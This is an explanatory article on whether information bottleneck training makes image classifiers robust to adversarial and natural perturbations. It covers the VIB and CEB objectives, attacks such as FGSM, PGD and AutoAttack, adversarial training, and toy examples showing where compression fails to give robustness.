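# Information bottlenecks as a defence against perturbed inputs in image classifiers

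## What is an information bottleneck, and which perturbations is it meant to resist?

The information bottleneck (IB) is a principle from information theory for choosing what to keep of a signal and what to discard. In an image classifier, which assigns a picture a label such as "truck" or "seven", it means learning an internal representation that carries much information about the label and little else about the picture. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) proposed the principle in *The information bottleneck method* as a way to define which information in a signal is relevant. One of their examples was speech, where a transcript has an entropy orders of magnitude lower than the recording yet loses nothing about the words. The original proposal did not concern security, but Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) reported in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* that networks trained on this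 principle were harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to the image.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a label Y that takes the value y with probability p(y), the entropy in bits is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Ten equally likely classes give log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. Two standard test sets with ten classes are MNIST, which has small grey images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs of animals and vehicles.

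Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), where H(Y|Z) is the entropy of Y that remains once Z is known. Suppose Y is one of ten equally likely digits and Z is whether that digit is even or odd. Knowing Z leaves five possible digits, which reduces the uncertainty from log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits to log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, so Z carries 1 bit of information about Y. Mutual information is symmetric, never negative, and zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

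An MNIST image has 784 pixels of 8 bits each, so it can hold up to 6,272 bits, while its label requires only 3.32. Most of what an image can contain, such as the slant and thickness of the stroke or specks in the background, is therefore irrelevant to classification, and a bottleneck should remove it.

The formal set-up is a chain, Y – X – Z. The image X and the label Y come from the world together, and the encoder, the part of the network that produces Z, receives only X. Whatever Z contains about Y has to come through the image. The data processing inequality then gives two limits:

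I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y) and I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;X).

Processing an image cannot create information about the label that the image lacked. Compression also has a limit, since a representation Z that identifies ten equally likely classes without error must carry at least log₂ 10 (about 3.32) bits about the image. Alemi and colleagues observed this limit on MNIST, where the error rate rose sharply once they compressed Z below it.

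### The objective and its trade-off

If the only aim were a high I(Z;Y), copying the image (Z = X) would be a perfect answer and a useless one. So Alemi and colleagues put a ceiling on I(Z;X) and then turned the ceiling into a penalty with a weight β ≥ 0:

maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X).

β sets how much information about the label an extra bit about the image must add to be worth keeping. At β = 0.5, it must add at least half a bit. At β = 0, there is no pressure to compress.

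The 1999 paper by Tishby and colleagues puts the weight on the other term. It minimises I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y), so β = 0 sends every input to a single point and a very large β preserves arbitrarily fine detail. Both forms express the same trade-off with β inverted, so a weight of 4 in one corresponds to 1/4 in the other. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (Kirsch, Lyle and Gal, 2020) traces the swap, which is easy to miss when comparing papers, to Alemi and colleagues. Work on robustness tends to use the later form, in which a larger β means more compression.

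Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai (2020), in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems*, solve a case small enough to check by hand. The input X is a fair coin flip, and the label Y differs from X with probability p. The best representation Z is a noisy copy of X that differs from it with probability q. If h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q, then I(Z;X) = 1 − h(q) and I(Z;Y) = 1 − h(p(1−q) + q(1−p)). For p = 0.1, three choices of q give the following values.

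| Noise q | I(Z;X), bits | I(Z;Y), bits | Objective at β = 0.2 | at β = 0.5 | at β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact copy) | 1.000 | 0.531 | 0.331 | 0.031 | −0.169 |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.214 | 0.054 | −0.052 |
| 0.5 (pure noise) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the three, the exact copy is best at β = 0.2 and the slightly noisy copy at β = 0.5. At β = 0.7 the best choice is to keep nothing, which reduces the classifier to guessing. In the middle row, discarding 0.47 bits about the input also discards 0.21 bits about the label. Compression would lose no information about the label Y if it produced a minimal sufficient statistic, meaning a summary that keeps everything about Y and nothing more. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in self-supervised learning, points out that most distributions have no exact one.

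Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for photographs, because exact methods cover little beyond small discrete problems and jointly Gaussian variables. The variational information bottleneck (VIB) of Alemi and colleagues therefore replaces I(Z;X) with an upper bound that a network can minimise. A later variant, the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), writes the weight on the compression term as e^(−ρ), so a smaller ρ means more compression.

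After the 1999 paper and before VIB, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) proposed viewing every deep network in these terms in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*. They observed that each layer receives input only from the layer before it, so the layers form a chain. By the data processing inequality, later layers cannot recover information about the label that an earlier layer loses. They argued that each layer should keep as much information as possible about Y and as little as possible about its own input, and that one could judge a network by plotting its layers against the best achievable trade-off. They wanted compression to improve generalisation, meaning accuracy on images outside the training set, because the guarantees one can prove from a finite sample get worse as the representation grows more complex. They ran no experiments, and their argument did not involve adversarial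 changes to the input.

Concept bottleneck models and the "bottleneck blocks" of residual networks have similar names but are unrelated to information bottlenecks. Concept bottleneck models predict human-readable concepts first and then the label from those concepts. Bottleneck blocks temporarily reduce the number of channels to save computation.

### Perturbations and their limits

A perturbation is any change to the input image that does not change its correct label. The literature on bottlenecks deals with two kinds. The first is natural corruption, which is not deliberate and includes sensor noise, blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression artefacts. Researchers measure resistance to it with sets of corrupted test images such as ImageNet-C. The second is adversarial perturbation, which someone computes to make a particular classifier fail.

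The adversarial problem is meaningful only if the size of the perturbation is limited, because otherwise an attacker could replace the whole image. The usual limits bound a distance between the original image x and the altered image x + δ. An L∞ limit of ε allows each pixel value to change by at most ε. An L2 limit bounds the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences, so the attacker may make small changes to many pixels or larger changes to a few.

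Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which papers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. An L∞ limit of 8/255, the common choice for CIFAR-10, lets each colour value change by at most eight of the 255 steps, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies these units on the grounds that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255, so a classifier should not react to smaller changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). An L2 limit of 0.5, also common, would allow a shift of about 2.3 steps in every value at once, or half the range in a single value.

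Limits differ between data sets, so robustness figures cannot be compared across them. MNIST papers often use an L∞ limit of 0.3, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 limit, because the digits are close to pure black and white. Too large a limit makes the test meaningless. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) note in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* that at ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. If a ten-class model still scores well above 10% at that limit, the attack was poor.

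What the attacker knows matters as much as the size of the change. With white-box access, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and so can compute its gradients. In a black-box setting, the attacker sees only outputs, or builds adversarial examples on a substitute network and hopes they also fool the target. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, attacked one of their CIFAR-10 networks with seven gradient steps. The network kept 50.0% accuracy when the attack used its own gradients, 64.2% when the gradients came from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from a copy trained only on ordinary images. The claims about bottlenecks mostly concern the white-box case.

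Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack has altered the images within a stated limit. Robust accuracy is an upper estimate of how well the model withstands all attacks within that limit, because a better attack may find adversarial examples that the first one missed.

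### From one gradient step to AutoAttack

The simplest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. Training a network means computing how the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, changes with each weight. FGSM computes instead how the loss changes with each pixel. The attacker runs the image through the network, compares the output with the true label, propagates the gradient back to the input, keeps only its sign, and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

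x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the weights.

The sign rule follows from a linear approximation. If the output depends on a weighted sum of the pixels, the most damaging change under an L∞ limit is to push each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so that the effects add up. With 3,072 values and ε = 8/255, the sum shifts by about 96 times the average size of a weight. If the signs were random, most contributions would cancel, and for weights of similar size the typical shift would be less than twice that size. This explains how a change that a person hardly notices can overturn a prediction, and why random noise of the same amplitude usually does not. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate of an undefended neural network to 89.4%. For L2 limits, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs. *Threat of Adversarial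 Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, lists this variant as the "Fast Gradient L2" method.

Networks are only roughly linear, and one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the standard test, takes many small steps instead:

1. Start from a random point within the limit around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss there and take a step of size α in the direction of its sign.
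3. If the result lies outside the limit, project it back to the nearest allowed point. For L∞ this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

A random restart repeats the procedure from a new starting point, and the attack succeeds on an image if any run does. The loss has many local peaks, so a single run can get stuck on a low one. Attacks with more steps and restarts find more errors. On an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand attack, accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps and one start, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. On their CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% after seven PGD steps and 45.8% after twenty.

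They also found that the peaks, though far apart, had very similar heights, even over 100,000 restarts on a single image. They therefore conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. This conjecture held up fairly well for networks like theirs, but it was too optimistic as a general claim about defences.

An earlier attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner instead looks for the smallest change that flips the label. It minimises the squared length of the perturbation δ plus a constant c times a penalty. The penalty is the correct class's logit (its raw score, before the network converts scores to probabilities) minus the highest logit among the other classes. It stops falling once the other class leads by a chosen margin. The attacker tries several values of c and keeps the smallest perturbation that works. Many later papers use only the penalty and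 minimise it with PGD, as Mądry and colleagues did.

Working with logits avoids the vanishing gradients that can stop PGD. PGD normally tries to increase the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks towards zero as the network's probability for the correct class approaches 1. Rounding can make the gradient exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients vanished for almost every pixel. Dividing all its logits by a constant, which doesn't change any of its decisions, was enough to make PGD effective again. Vanishing gradients are one form of gradient obfuscation, in which a model's gradients mislead the attacker even though adversarial examples exist.

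Their remedy was AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with fixed settings, so its results don't depend on someone tuning it for each new defence. Two of the four are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, starting at 2ε and checking progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best value has stalled, they halve the step and resume from the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy as its loss, and the other uses the gap between the logits of the correct class and a rival, divided by another difference of logits so that rescaling them has no effect. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries per image, and keeps those that help. An image counts as robust only if all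 four attacks fail.

Croce and Hein ran the AutoAttack ensemble on 49 deterministic models from recent papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one. A network from Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and one MNIST model fell from 64.25% to zero. The defence with the vanishing gradients kept 79.67% under the cross-entropy version alone and 40.22% under the full ensemble. For classifiers with a random component, including bottleneck models with a noisy layer, they averaged 20 gradient computations at each step because a single noisy gradient is unreliable. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim that it finds everything. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack. It covered more than 120 defence models by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack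 Ensembles* (2022).

### Adversarial training

The defence against which any other has to measure itself is adversarial training, that is, training on adversarial examples generated along the way. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with the maximum taken over all allowed δ.

In practice, for each batch of training images, one runs PGD on every image against the current network, then updates the weights using the altered images and their correct labels.

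The strength of the attack used in training matters a great deal. Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST by training on such examples. Two networks trained on random noise of the same amplitude still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM examples, a first sign that resistance to noise does not guarantee resistance to an attacker. However, Mądry and colleagues found that, at large ε, networks trained on FGSM examples learn to handle that narrow set and have no robustness against PGD.

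Training against PGD works, but it takes much more computation than ordinary training. With seven attack steps per batch, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, the network needs roughly eight forward and backward passes where ordinary training needs one. The network also has to be large, since small networks trained this way ended up predicting the same class for every image. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, which was 87.3% for the wide CIFAR-10 network, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training.

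The IB objective, I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X), has no inner maximisation and contains no altered image, no ε and no distance between pictures. Training on it takes little computation because no attack has to run in the loop, but any robustness has to come as a by-product of compression. Korshunova and colleagues point out that such a loss does not explicitly penalise errors on perturbed inputs, so the network's decision boundaries can lie anywhere, including very close to the training images.

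## Why might compression make a classifier harder to fool?

An adversarial perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged, so it seems to be irrelevant information, and an encoder that keeps only what the label requires should discard it. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, give this argument a precise form. They call a random variable N a nuisance if it affects the image but is independent of the label, as the lighting in a photograph might be. Suppose Z is sufficient, so that it keeps everything the image reveals about the label. Then, for every nuisance N,

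I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y).

The representation Z depends on the label Y and the nuisance N only through the image X, so I(Z;X) is at least the information Z carries about Y and N together, which is I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N). Since N and Y are independent, conditioning on N cannot reduce the information Z carries about Y, so I(Z;Y|N) is at least I(Z;Y), which equals I(X;Y) because Z is sufficient. I(Z;N) is therefore at most I(Z;X) − I(X;Y). With ten equally likely classes that the image fully determines, I(X;Y) is 3.32 bits, so a sufficient Z that carries 5 bits about the image can hold at most 1.68 bits about any nuisance, and one that carries 3.32 bits can hold none.

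The theorem is sound, but it covers only nuisances that are independent of the label. An adversarial perturbation generally depends on the label, because an attacker computes it from the image, the true label and the network's weights. The inequality also concerns only the distribution of natural images. Under that distribution, a minimal sufficient Z treats all images of a class alike, but an attacked image may lie where natural images practically never occur, and the theorem does not constrain the encoder there.

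### Noise in the representation

Alemi and colleagues gave another explanation for the robustness they measured. Their encoder maps each image to a distribution of codes instead of a single point, and they argued that small, idiosyncratic changes pass less easily through such a layer. In *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, Fischer and Alemi (2020) start from a similar idea, that a classifier should be more robust if it is less sensitive to changes in its input.

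Their CEB models make the noise argument easy to quantify. The encoder computes a mean code f(x) and adds Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every dimension. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how distinguishable two distributions are, then depends only on the distance between the means:

KL(p(z|x) ‖ p(z|x′)) = ½ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖².

A shift of 1 gives 0.5 nats. If someone saw one noisy code and guessed which of the two images produced it, they would be right 69% of the time. A shift of 3 gives 4.5 nats, and the guess would be right 93% of the time. CEB training penalises half the squared distance between f(x) and a learned mean for the image's class, which favours networks that keep the codes of a class close together.

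However, the noise has a fixed size in Z, whereas the attacker's limit applies to X. The formula does not restrict how far f can move when every pixel changes by 8/255. If the encoder amplifies that change into a shift of 3, the noise no longer hides it. Fischer and Alemi also remove the noise at test time and classify the mean code, so any benefit in their models must come from how the noise and the penalty affected the weights during training.

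### Average information and worst-case attacks

The mutual information I(Z;X) is the KL divergence between the distribution of codes for one image and the overall distribution of codes, averaged over all images. Suppose this divergence is 3 nats for 999 images in every thousand and 100 nats for the last one. The average is 3.1 nats, close to the 3 nats of an encoder with no such exception, but an attacker needs only the exceptional images.

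*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) draws the same contrast between the average loss of ordinary training and the worst-case loss of adversarial training. In practice the average in the IB penalty is narrower still, because the VIB loss computes the penalty on the training images, not on the perturbed images that an attacker will find later. Korshunova and colleagues cite work by Cemgil and colleagues on the β-VAE, a related generative model that compresses images in order to reconstruct them. Cemgil and colleagues attributed the model's lack of robustness to an objective that does not control the encoder away from the training data. Raising β was not enough, and they also had to force the encoder to be smooth.

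Another approach builds the worst case into the information term. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) considers every distribution of inputs that an attacker could produce by moving each image a limited distance, and trains the encoder to keep the mutual information between its input and output high even for the worst of them. Unlike a bottleneck, which limits information about the input, this method maximises it. It aims for a representation that stays informative under attack and does not try to make that representation small.

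*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) proposed a different complexity term and reported that it tracks a model's vulnerability under attack where the standard term, I(Z;X), does not. Tracking vulnerability is a weaker result than reducing it, but this fits the suspicion that I(Z;X) measures the wrong thing.

### Why a compressed code can still be fragile

A code Z can hold very little information about an image and still be easy to change. For example, an encoder might compute a weighted sum of the pixels and output 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Z then holds at most one bit about the image, the minimum an error-free classifier needs for two equally likely classes. But a tiny perturbation can change the code of an image whose sum is just above zero. With thousands of pixels, even a fairly large sum may be pushed below zero, because many small changes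 add up.

*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) traces the problem to the fact that mutual information does not change under a bijection, a one-to-one transformation that can be undone. If a representation places two classes in tight clusters far apart, its points can be rearranged so that the classes are finely interleaved. As long as no two points merge, I(Z;X) and I(Z;Y) stay the same, but a small movement in Z now changes the class. The paper therefore lists "maximally compressed" and "robust" as separate properties of a good representation, and the IB objective addresses only the first.

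They also show that in a deterministic network with continuous inputs and smooth activation functions such as tanh, I(Z;X) is infinite for almost every choice of weights, so penalizing it cannot guide training. They attribute the good results of bottleneck training mostly to the noise and the substitute bounds that make the problem tractable, rather than to the IB principle. They suggest designing penalties that enforce robustness directly.

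The same invariance applies to the input. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, observe that the standard objective yields the same features however one rescales X. For example, an input feature might be +1 for one class and −1 for the other in one data set, but +0.001 and −0.001 in a second. The feature carries one bit about the label in both. An attacker who can change it by 0.01 is harmless in the first data set and always succeeds in the second. VIB partly avoids the invariance in Z, because its bound compares the codes with a fixed Gaussian and so gives Z a scale. But VIB doesn't account for the scale of X or for how an attacker can change X.

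### A toy problem that should favour the bottleneck

Korshunova and colleagues tested the mechanism on a problem in which ignoring the weaker feature costs nothing. The label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and there are two features:

- x₁ is uniform between 0 and 10 if y = +1, and between −10 and 0 if y = −1.
- x₂ has the same sign as y with probability 0.9 and the opposite sign otherwise. Its size is uniform between 0 and 1.

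The sign of x₁ determines the label, so it carries 1 bit of information about the label. The sign of x₂ carries 1 − h(0.1) = 0.53 bits and adds nothing once x₁ is known. The ideal bottleneck keeps the sign of x₁ and discards everything else. That code is fairly robust, since x₁ usually has to change a lot before its sign flips.

The classifier trained with VIB still used x₂, which left it open to a trivial attack that adds 1 to x₂ or subtracts 1 from it, depending on the label. To measure the effect, Korshunova and colleagues drew test points only from the rare regions where x₂ has the wrong sign. They avoided an ordinary L∞ attack because it could also push a small x₁ across zero, which would change the correct label.

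The attack on x₂ does more harm when the classifier gives x₂ more weight. With w = 1, the rule "predict the sign of x₁ + w·x₂" is 99.5% accurate on clean data and 94% accurate after the attack. With w = 5, it is 97.5% accurate on clean data and 70% accurate after the attack. Someone who looked only at clean accuracy would see a drop of 2 percentage points and could easily miss the drop of 24 points under attack.

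Korshunova and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the failure, including the training algorithm, the approximate objective and the conflict between its two terms, and say there may be others they do not understand. *Discovery and Separation of Features for Invariant Representation Learning* (2019) argues more generally that optimising the IB objective removes nuisances in theory, but is difficult in practice and needs an encoder powerful enough to separate them from the useful factors. The noise may also contribute. If the encoder cannot turn x₁ into a sharp yes-or-no signal, the added noise makes values of x₁ near zero ambiguous, and x₂ then helps to resolve them. Whichever explanation is right, this is a failure of training, because the true optimum of the IB objective would have been robust.

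### A toy problem in which the objective itself favours fragile features

The second problem comes from Tsipras and colleagues. Again y is −1 or +1. The feature x₁ equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. The other features, x₂ to x₁₀₁ in the version that Korshunova and colleagues used, are independent Gaussians with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = 0.3. The sign of each of these 100 features matches the label only about 62% of the time, but the sign of their average matches it about 99.9% of the time. The average has mean 0.3y and standard deviation 1/√100 = 0.1, so its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations.

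An attacker who can change each feature by up to 2η = 0.6 can subtract 0.6y from every Gaussian feature, which moves its mean from ηy to −ηy. The average then gives the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The attacker cannot flip the sign of x₁, because a change of 0.6 is too small to turn +1 into a negative number. A classifier that used x₁ alone would be 95% accurate with or without the attack.

Korshunova and colleagues remark that one might expect an IB model to be robust here, since the cost of compression should push it towards the single highly predictive feature. The arithmetic points the other way. Compare two codes of one bit each:

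| Code Z | I(Z;X), bits | I(Z;Y), bits | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.71 | 95% | 95% |
| Sign of the average of the other 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Both codes have the same I(Z;X), but the fragile one has higher I(Z;Y), so it scores higher on I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X) at every β. Combining a hundred weak features into one number takes no more capacity than copying a single strong one. An optimal classifier would use all 101 features, but it would rely far more on the Gaussians together than on x₁, because x₁ contributes ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 nats of log-odds and the Gaussians contribute 18 on average.

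Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid this conflict. Any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) against this attack, where p is the reliability of x₁. For p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

Korshunova and colleagues trained a VIB model with a 25-dimensional bottleneck on this problem. The model appeared robust when it averaged predictions over 12 codes sampled from the noisy layer (stochastic mode), but not when it passed only the mean code to the decoder (mean mode). Both modes use the same weights. If the encoder had discarded the Gaussian features, an attack on them would not have changed the mean code. The code probably still contained those features, with the sampling noise masking their effect. The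 experiment also reproduced the conflict between clean and robust accuracy.

This example is limited evidence because the Gaussian features look exactly like those of the opposite class after the attack, so the correct label has arguably changed under the data distribution. Korshunova and colleagues mention this, along with published doubts about whether the problem resembles real images. However, Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern on MNIST. When they trained an ordinary linear classifier only on features that correlated well with the label, it became robust without adversarial training, and adding weaker features raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness. Discarding information can therefore help, but the researchers chose what to discard by looking at each feature separately, and the IB objective contains no such rule.

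Adversarial training handles the toy problem better. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a standard linear classifier, a support vector machine, has more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy when the Gaussian features are slightly stronger (η of at least 0.4 when there are 100 of them) and p is at most 0.975. When the same classifier is trained on the worst-case loss, its clean accuracy and its robust accuracy against any change smaller than 1 are both p.

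### A penalty on sensitivity

Pensia and colleagues keep the bottleneck framework but add the missing property to the objective. They measure how strongly the distribution of Z reacts to small changes in the image with the Fisher information:

Φ(Z|X) = E[ ‖∇ₓ log p(Z|X)‖² ].

The gradient is taken with respect to the pixels, and the expectation E runs over the images and the noise in the encoder. If a small change to the image barely alters the probabilities of the codes, Φ is small. Their robust information bottleneck then solves

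minimise −I(Z;Y) + β I(Z;X) + λ Φ(Z|X),

where λ sets the price of sensitivity. (The paper itself writes γ and β for these two weights.)

For a linear encoder with Z equal to AX plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, Φ is the sum of the squared entries of A, so the penalty is ordinary weight decay on the encoder. For any smooth encoder, a perturbation of small length ε changes the distribution of codes by a KL divergence of at most about ε²Φ/2, where Φ is evaluated at that image. (The paper states this as an equality, but its proof ends in an inequality.) The noise argument put no limit on this change. In the linear case, if A has a single row of length 3, then Φ = 9, and a perturbation of length 0.5 can shift the mean code by at most 1.5, which gives a KL divergence of at most 1.125 nats.

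Pensia and colleagues also prove that a limit on Φ implies a limit on I(Z;X), so low sensitivity guarantees some compression. A compressed representation can still be sensitive, as with the one-bit code, so they consider dropping the I(Z;X) term.

When X and Y are jointly Gaussian, they prove that the best Z is a linear function of X plus Gaussian noise. The solution is simplest if every direction in X has the same variance σ² and if one replaces −I(Z;Y) with the mean squared error of the best prediction of Y from Z, dropping I(Z;X). Let u₁, u₂, … be the eigenvectors of Σ_xy Σ_yx, where Σ_xy is the matrix of covariances between X and Y and Σ_yx is its transpose, and let s₁, s₂, … be the eigenvalues. The encoder measures X along each uᵢ and multiplies the result by √dᵢ/σ, where

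dᵢ = √(sᵢ/λ) − 1 if sᵢ ≥ λ, and dᵢ = 0 otherwise.

For example, if two directions have s₁ = 4 and s₂ = 1, the encoder uses both at λ = 0.25, with d₁ = 3 and d₂ = 1. At λ = 1 it uses only the first, with d₁ = 1, and at λ = 4 it outputs pure noise. The ordinary Gaussian bottleneck, which Zaidi and colleagues describe, is also a noisy linear projection that loses directions one at a time as compression increases. If Y is a single number and all input directions have equal variance, both methods choose the same direction and can differ only in how much they amplify it.

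The two differ when the variances are unequal. Pensia and colleagues illustrate this with two classes centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with variance 2 in the first coordinate and 0.2 in the second. The second coordinate is far more reliable, so an ordinary linear classifier relies on it almost exclusively. This makes the classifier vulnerable, because an attacker can apply the whole perturbation to that coordinate. In this example, a cap on Φ amounts to a cap R on the length of the weight vector w. Working out their solution for three values of R gives the following directions, with accuracies for the noise-free rule "predict the class from the sign of w·x".

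| Cap R on the length of w | Angle of w from the first axis | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under an L2 attack of length 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84° | 99.0% | 49.5% |
| 1 | 68° | 97.4% | 61.7% |
| 0.5 | 55° | 94.1% | 62.9% |

A tighter cap makes the classifier spread its weight across the coordinates, so clean accuracy falls and robust accuracy rises, but only up to a point. If the classifier instead uses the noisy Z, as Pensia and colleagues' does, the noise dominates as R approaches zero and accuracy falls towards 50% with or without an attack.

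The penalty also gives a guarantee of sorts. For a classifier that takes a vote over many noisy codes, let the margin be the gap between the probabilities of the winning class and the runner-up. Pensia and colleagues show that, for a randomly chosen image, the probability that no perturbation of length up to ε changes the prediction is at least

P(margin > m) − ε²Φ/m²,

apart from terms that vanish faster than ε². If 95% of images have a margin above 0.5, with Φ = 4 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 95% − 16% = 79%. It covers every direction in which the attacker might move, which the average I(Z;X) does not. But Φ is itself an average over images, and the neglected terms may be large at realistic values of ε. Pensia and colleagues call their penalty identical to the objective of adversarial training, which seems too strong. Adversarial training searches for the worst perturbation of a finite size,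 and Φ measures only the local slope.

Pensia and colleagues ran modest experiments on MNIST. Against FGSM at ε = 0.1, a one-layer network without the penalty kept 14.31% accuracy and a deeper one kept 2.6%. Increasing the penalty raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy in both networks, but too large a penalty also lowered robust accuracy in the deeper one. PGD reduced the deeper network's accuracy more than FGSM did, though the penalty's relative effect followed the same trend. They acknowledge that they could defeat the classifier with stronger attacks.

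## How is a noisy bottleneck layer built and trained?

Training on the IB objective, I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X), requires both terms to change smoothly with the weights. In a network without randomness, I(Z;X) is typically infinite or constant, so a bottleneck layer adds random noise to the code Z.

### Mutual information in a network without noise

*Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves the infinite case by using ever finer intervals. Suppose a network turns a continuous input X into one continuous output Z, and the range of Z is split into n equally likely intervals. X determines which interval Z falls in, so X and Z share at least log₂ n bits, or about 10 bits for a thousand intervals and 20 for a million. Since n has no limit, the mutual information is infinite. Amjad and Geiger add that any finite estimate of it from a data sample reflects the estimator and the data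 more than the true value.

On a real computer, the set of possible inputs is finite, and so is the mutual information I(X;Z) between the input X and its code Z, as *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) points out. But I(X;Z) is still not useful for training a deterministic network with activations such as tanh or the sigmoid. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) explains that such a network gives different inputs different codes, even if the differences are tiny. The code therefore keeps all the information about X, and I(X;Z) equals the entropy of X whatever the weights are. For 60,000 distinct MNIST training images, each equally likely, I(X;Z) stays at log₂ 60,000 ≈ 15.9 bits throughout training, so a penalty on it has zero gradient.

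Some researchers nevertheless plotted I(X;Z) for such networks after rounding the activations into bins, and saw it rise and fall during training. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy report that the binning caused these changes. The binned quantity actually measures how closely the codes of same-class images cluster.

Adding noise to a layer's output makes nearby codes overlap, so the information penalty depends on the weights and gradient descent can reduce it. Let Z = f(X) + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with variance 1, and suppose the values of f(X) follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 3. Then I(X;Z) = ½ log₂(1 + 3²) = 1.66 bits. If training halves the output weights, the standard deviation falls to 1.5 and the information falls to 0.85 bits.

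### The two bounds behind VIB

Noise makes I(Z;X) finite, but computing it still requires the distribution of codes over all possible images, and computing I(Z;Y) also requires an unknown distribution. Alemi and colleagues replace both with distributions that a program can evaluate, chosen so that the sign of the error in each estimate is known.

The label term comes first. Writing E for the average over images, labels and noise,

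I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + E[log p(y|z)].

Here p(y|z) is the true probability of label y given the code z. To compute it, one would have to consider every image that could have produced z. The decoder, a network that outputs its own probabilities q(y|z), takes its place. For any z, the average of log p(y|z) exceeds the average of log q(y|z) by the KL divergence between the two distributions, which is never negative. Therefore

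I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|z)].

H(Y) depends only on the data, so it doesn't affect training. The other term is the negative of the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. With ten equally likely classes and a cross-entropy of 0.1 nats, Z must carry at least 2.30 − 0.10 = 2.20 nats of information about the label.

The compression term is

I(Z;X) = E[log p(z|x) − log p(z)].

The encoder supplies p(z|x). The marginal p(z), which is the distribution of codes averaged over all images, is the intractable part. VIB replaces it with a fixed distribution r(z), usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. The result is

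E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))] = I(Z;X) + KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)) ≥ I(Z;X).

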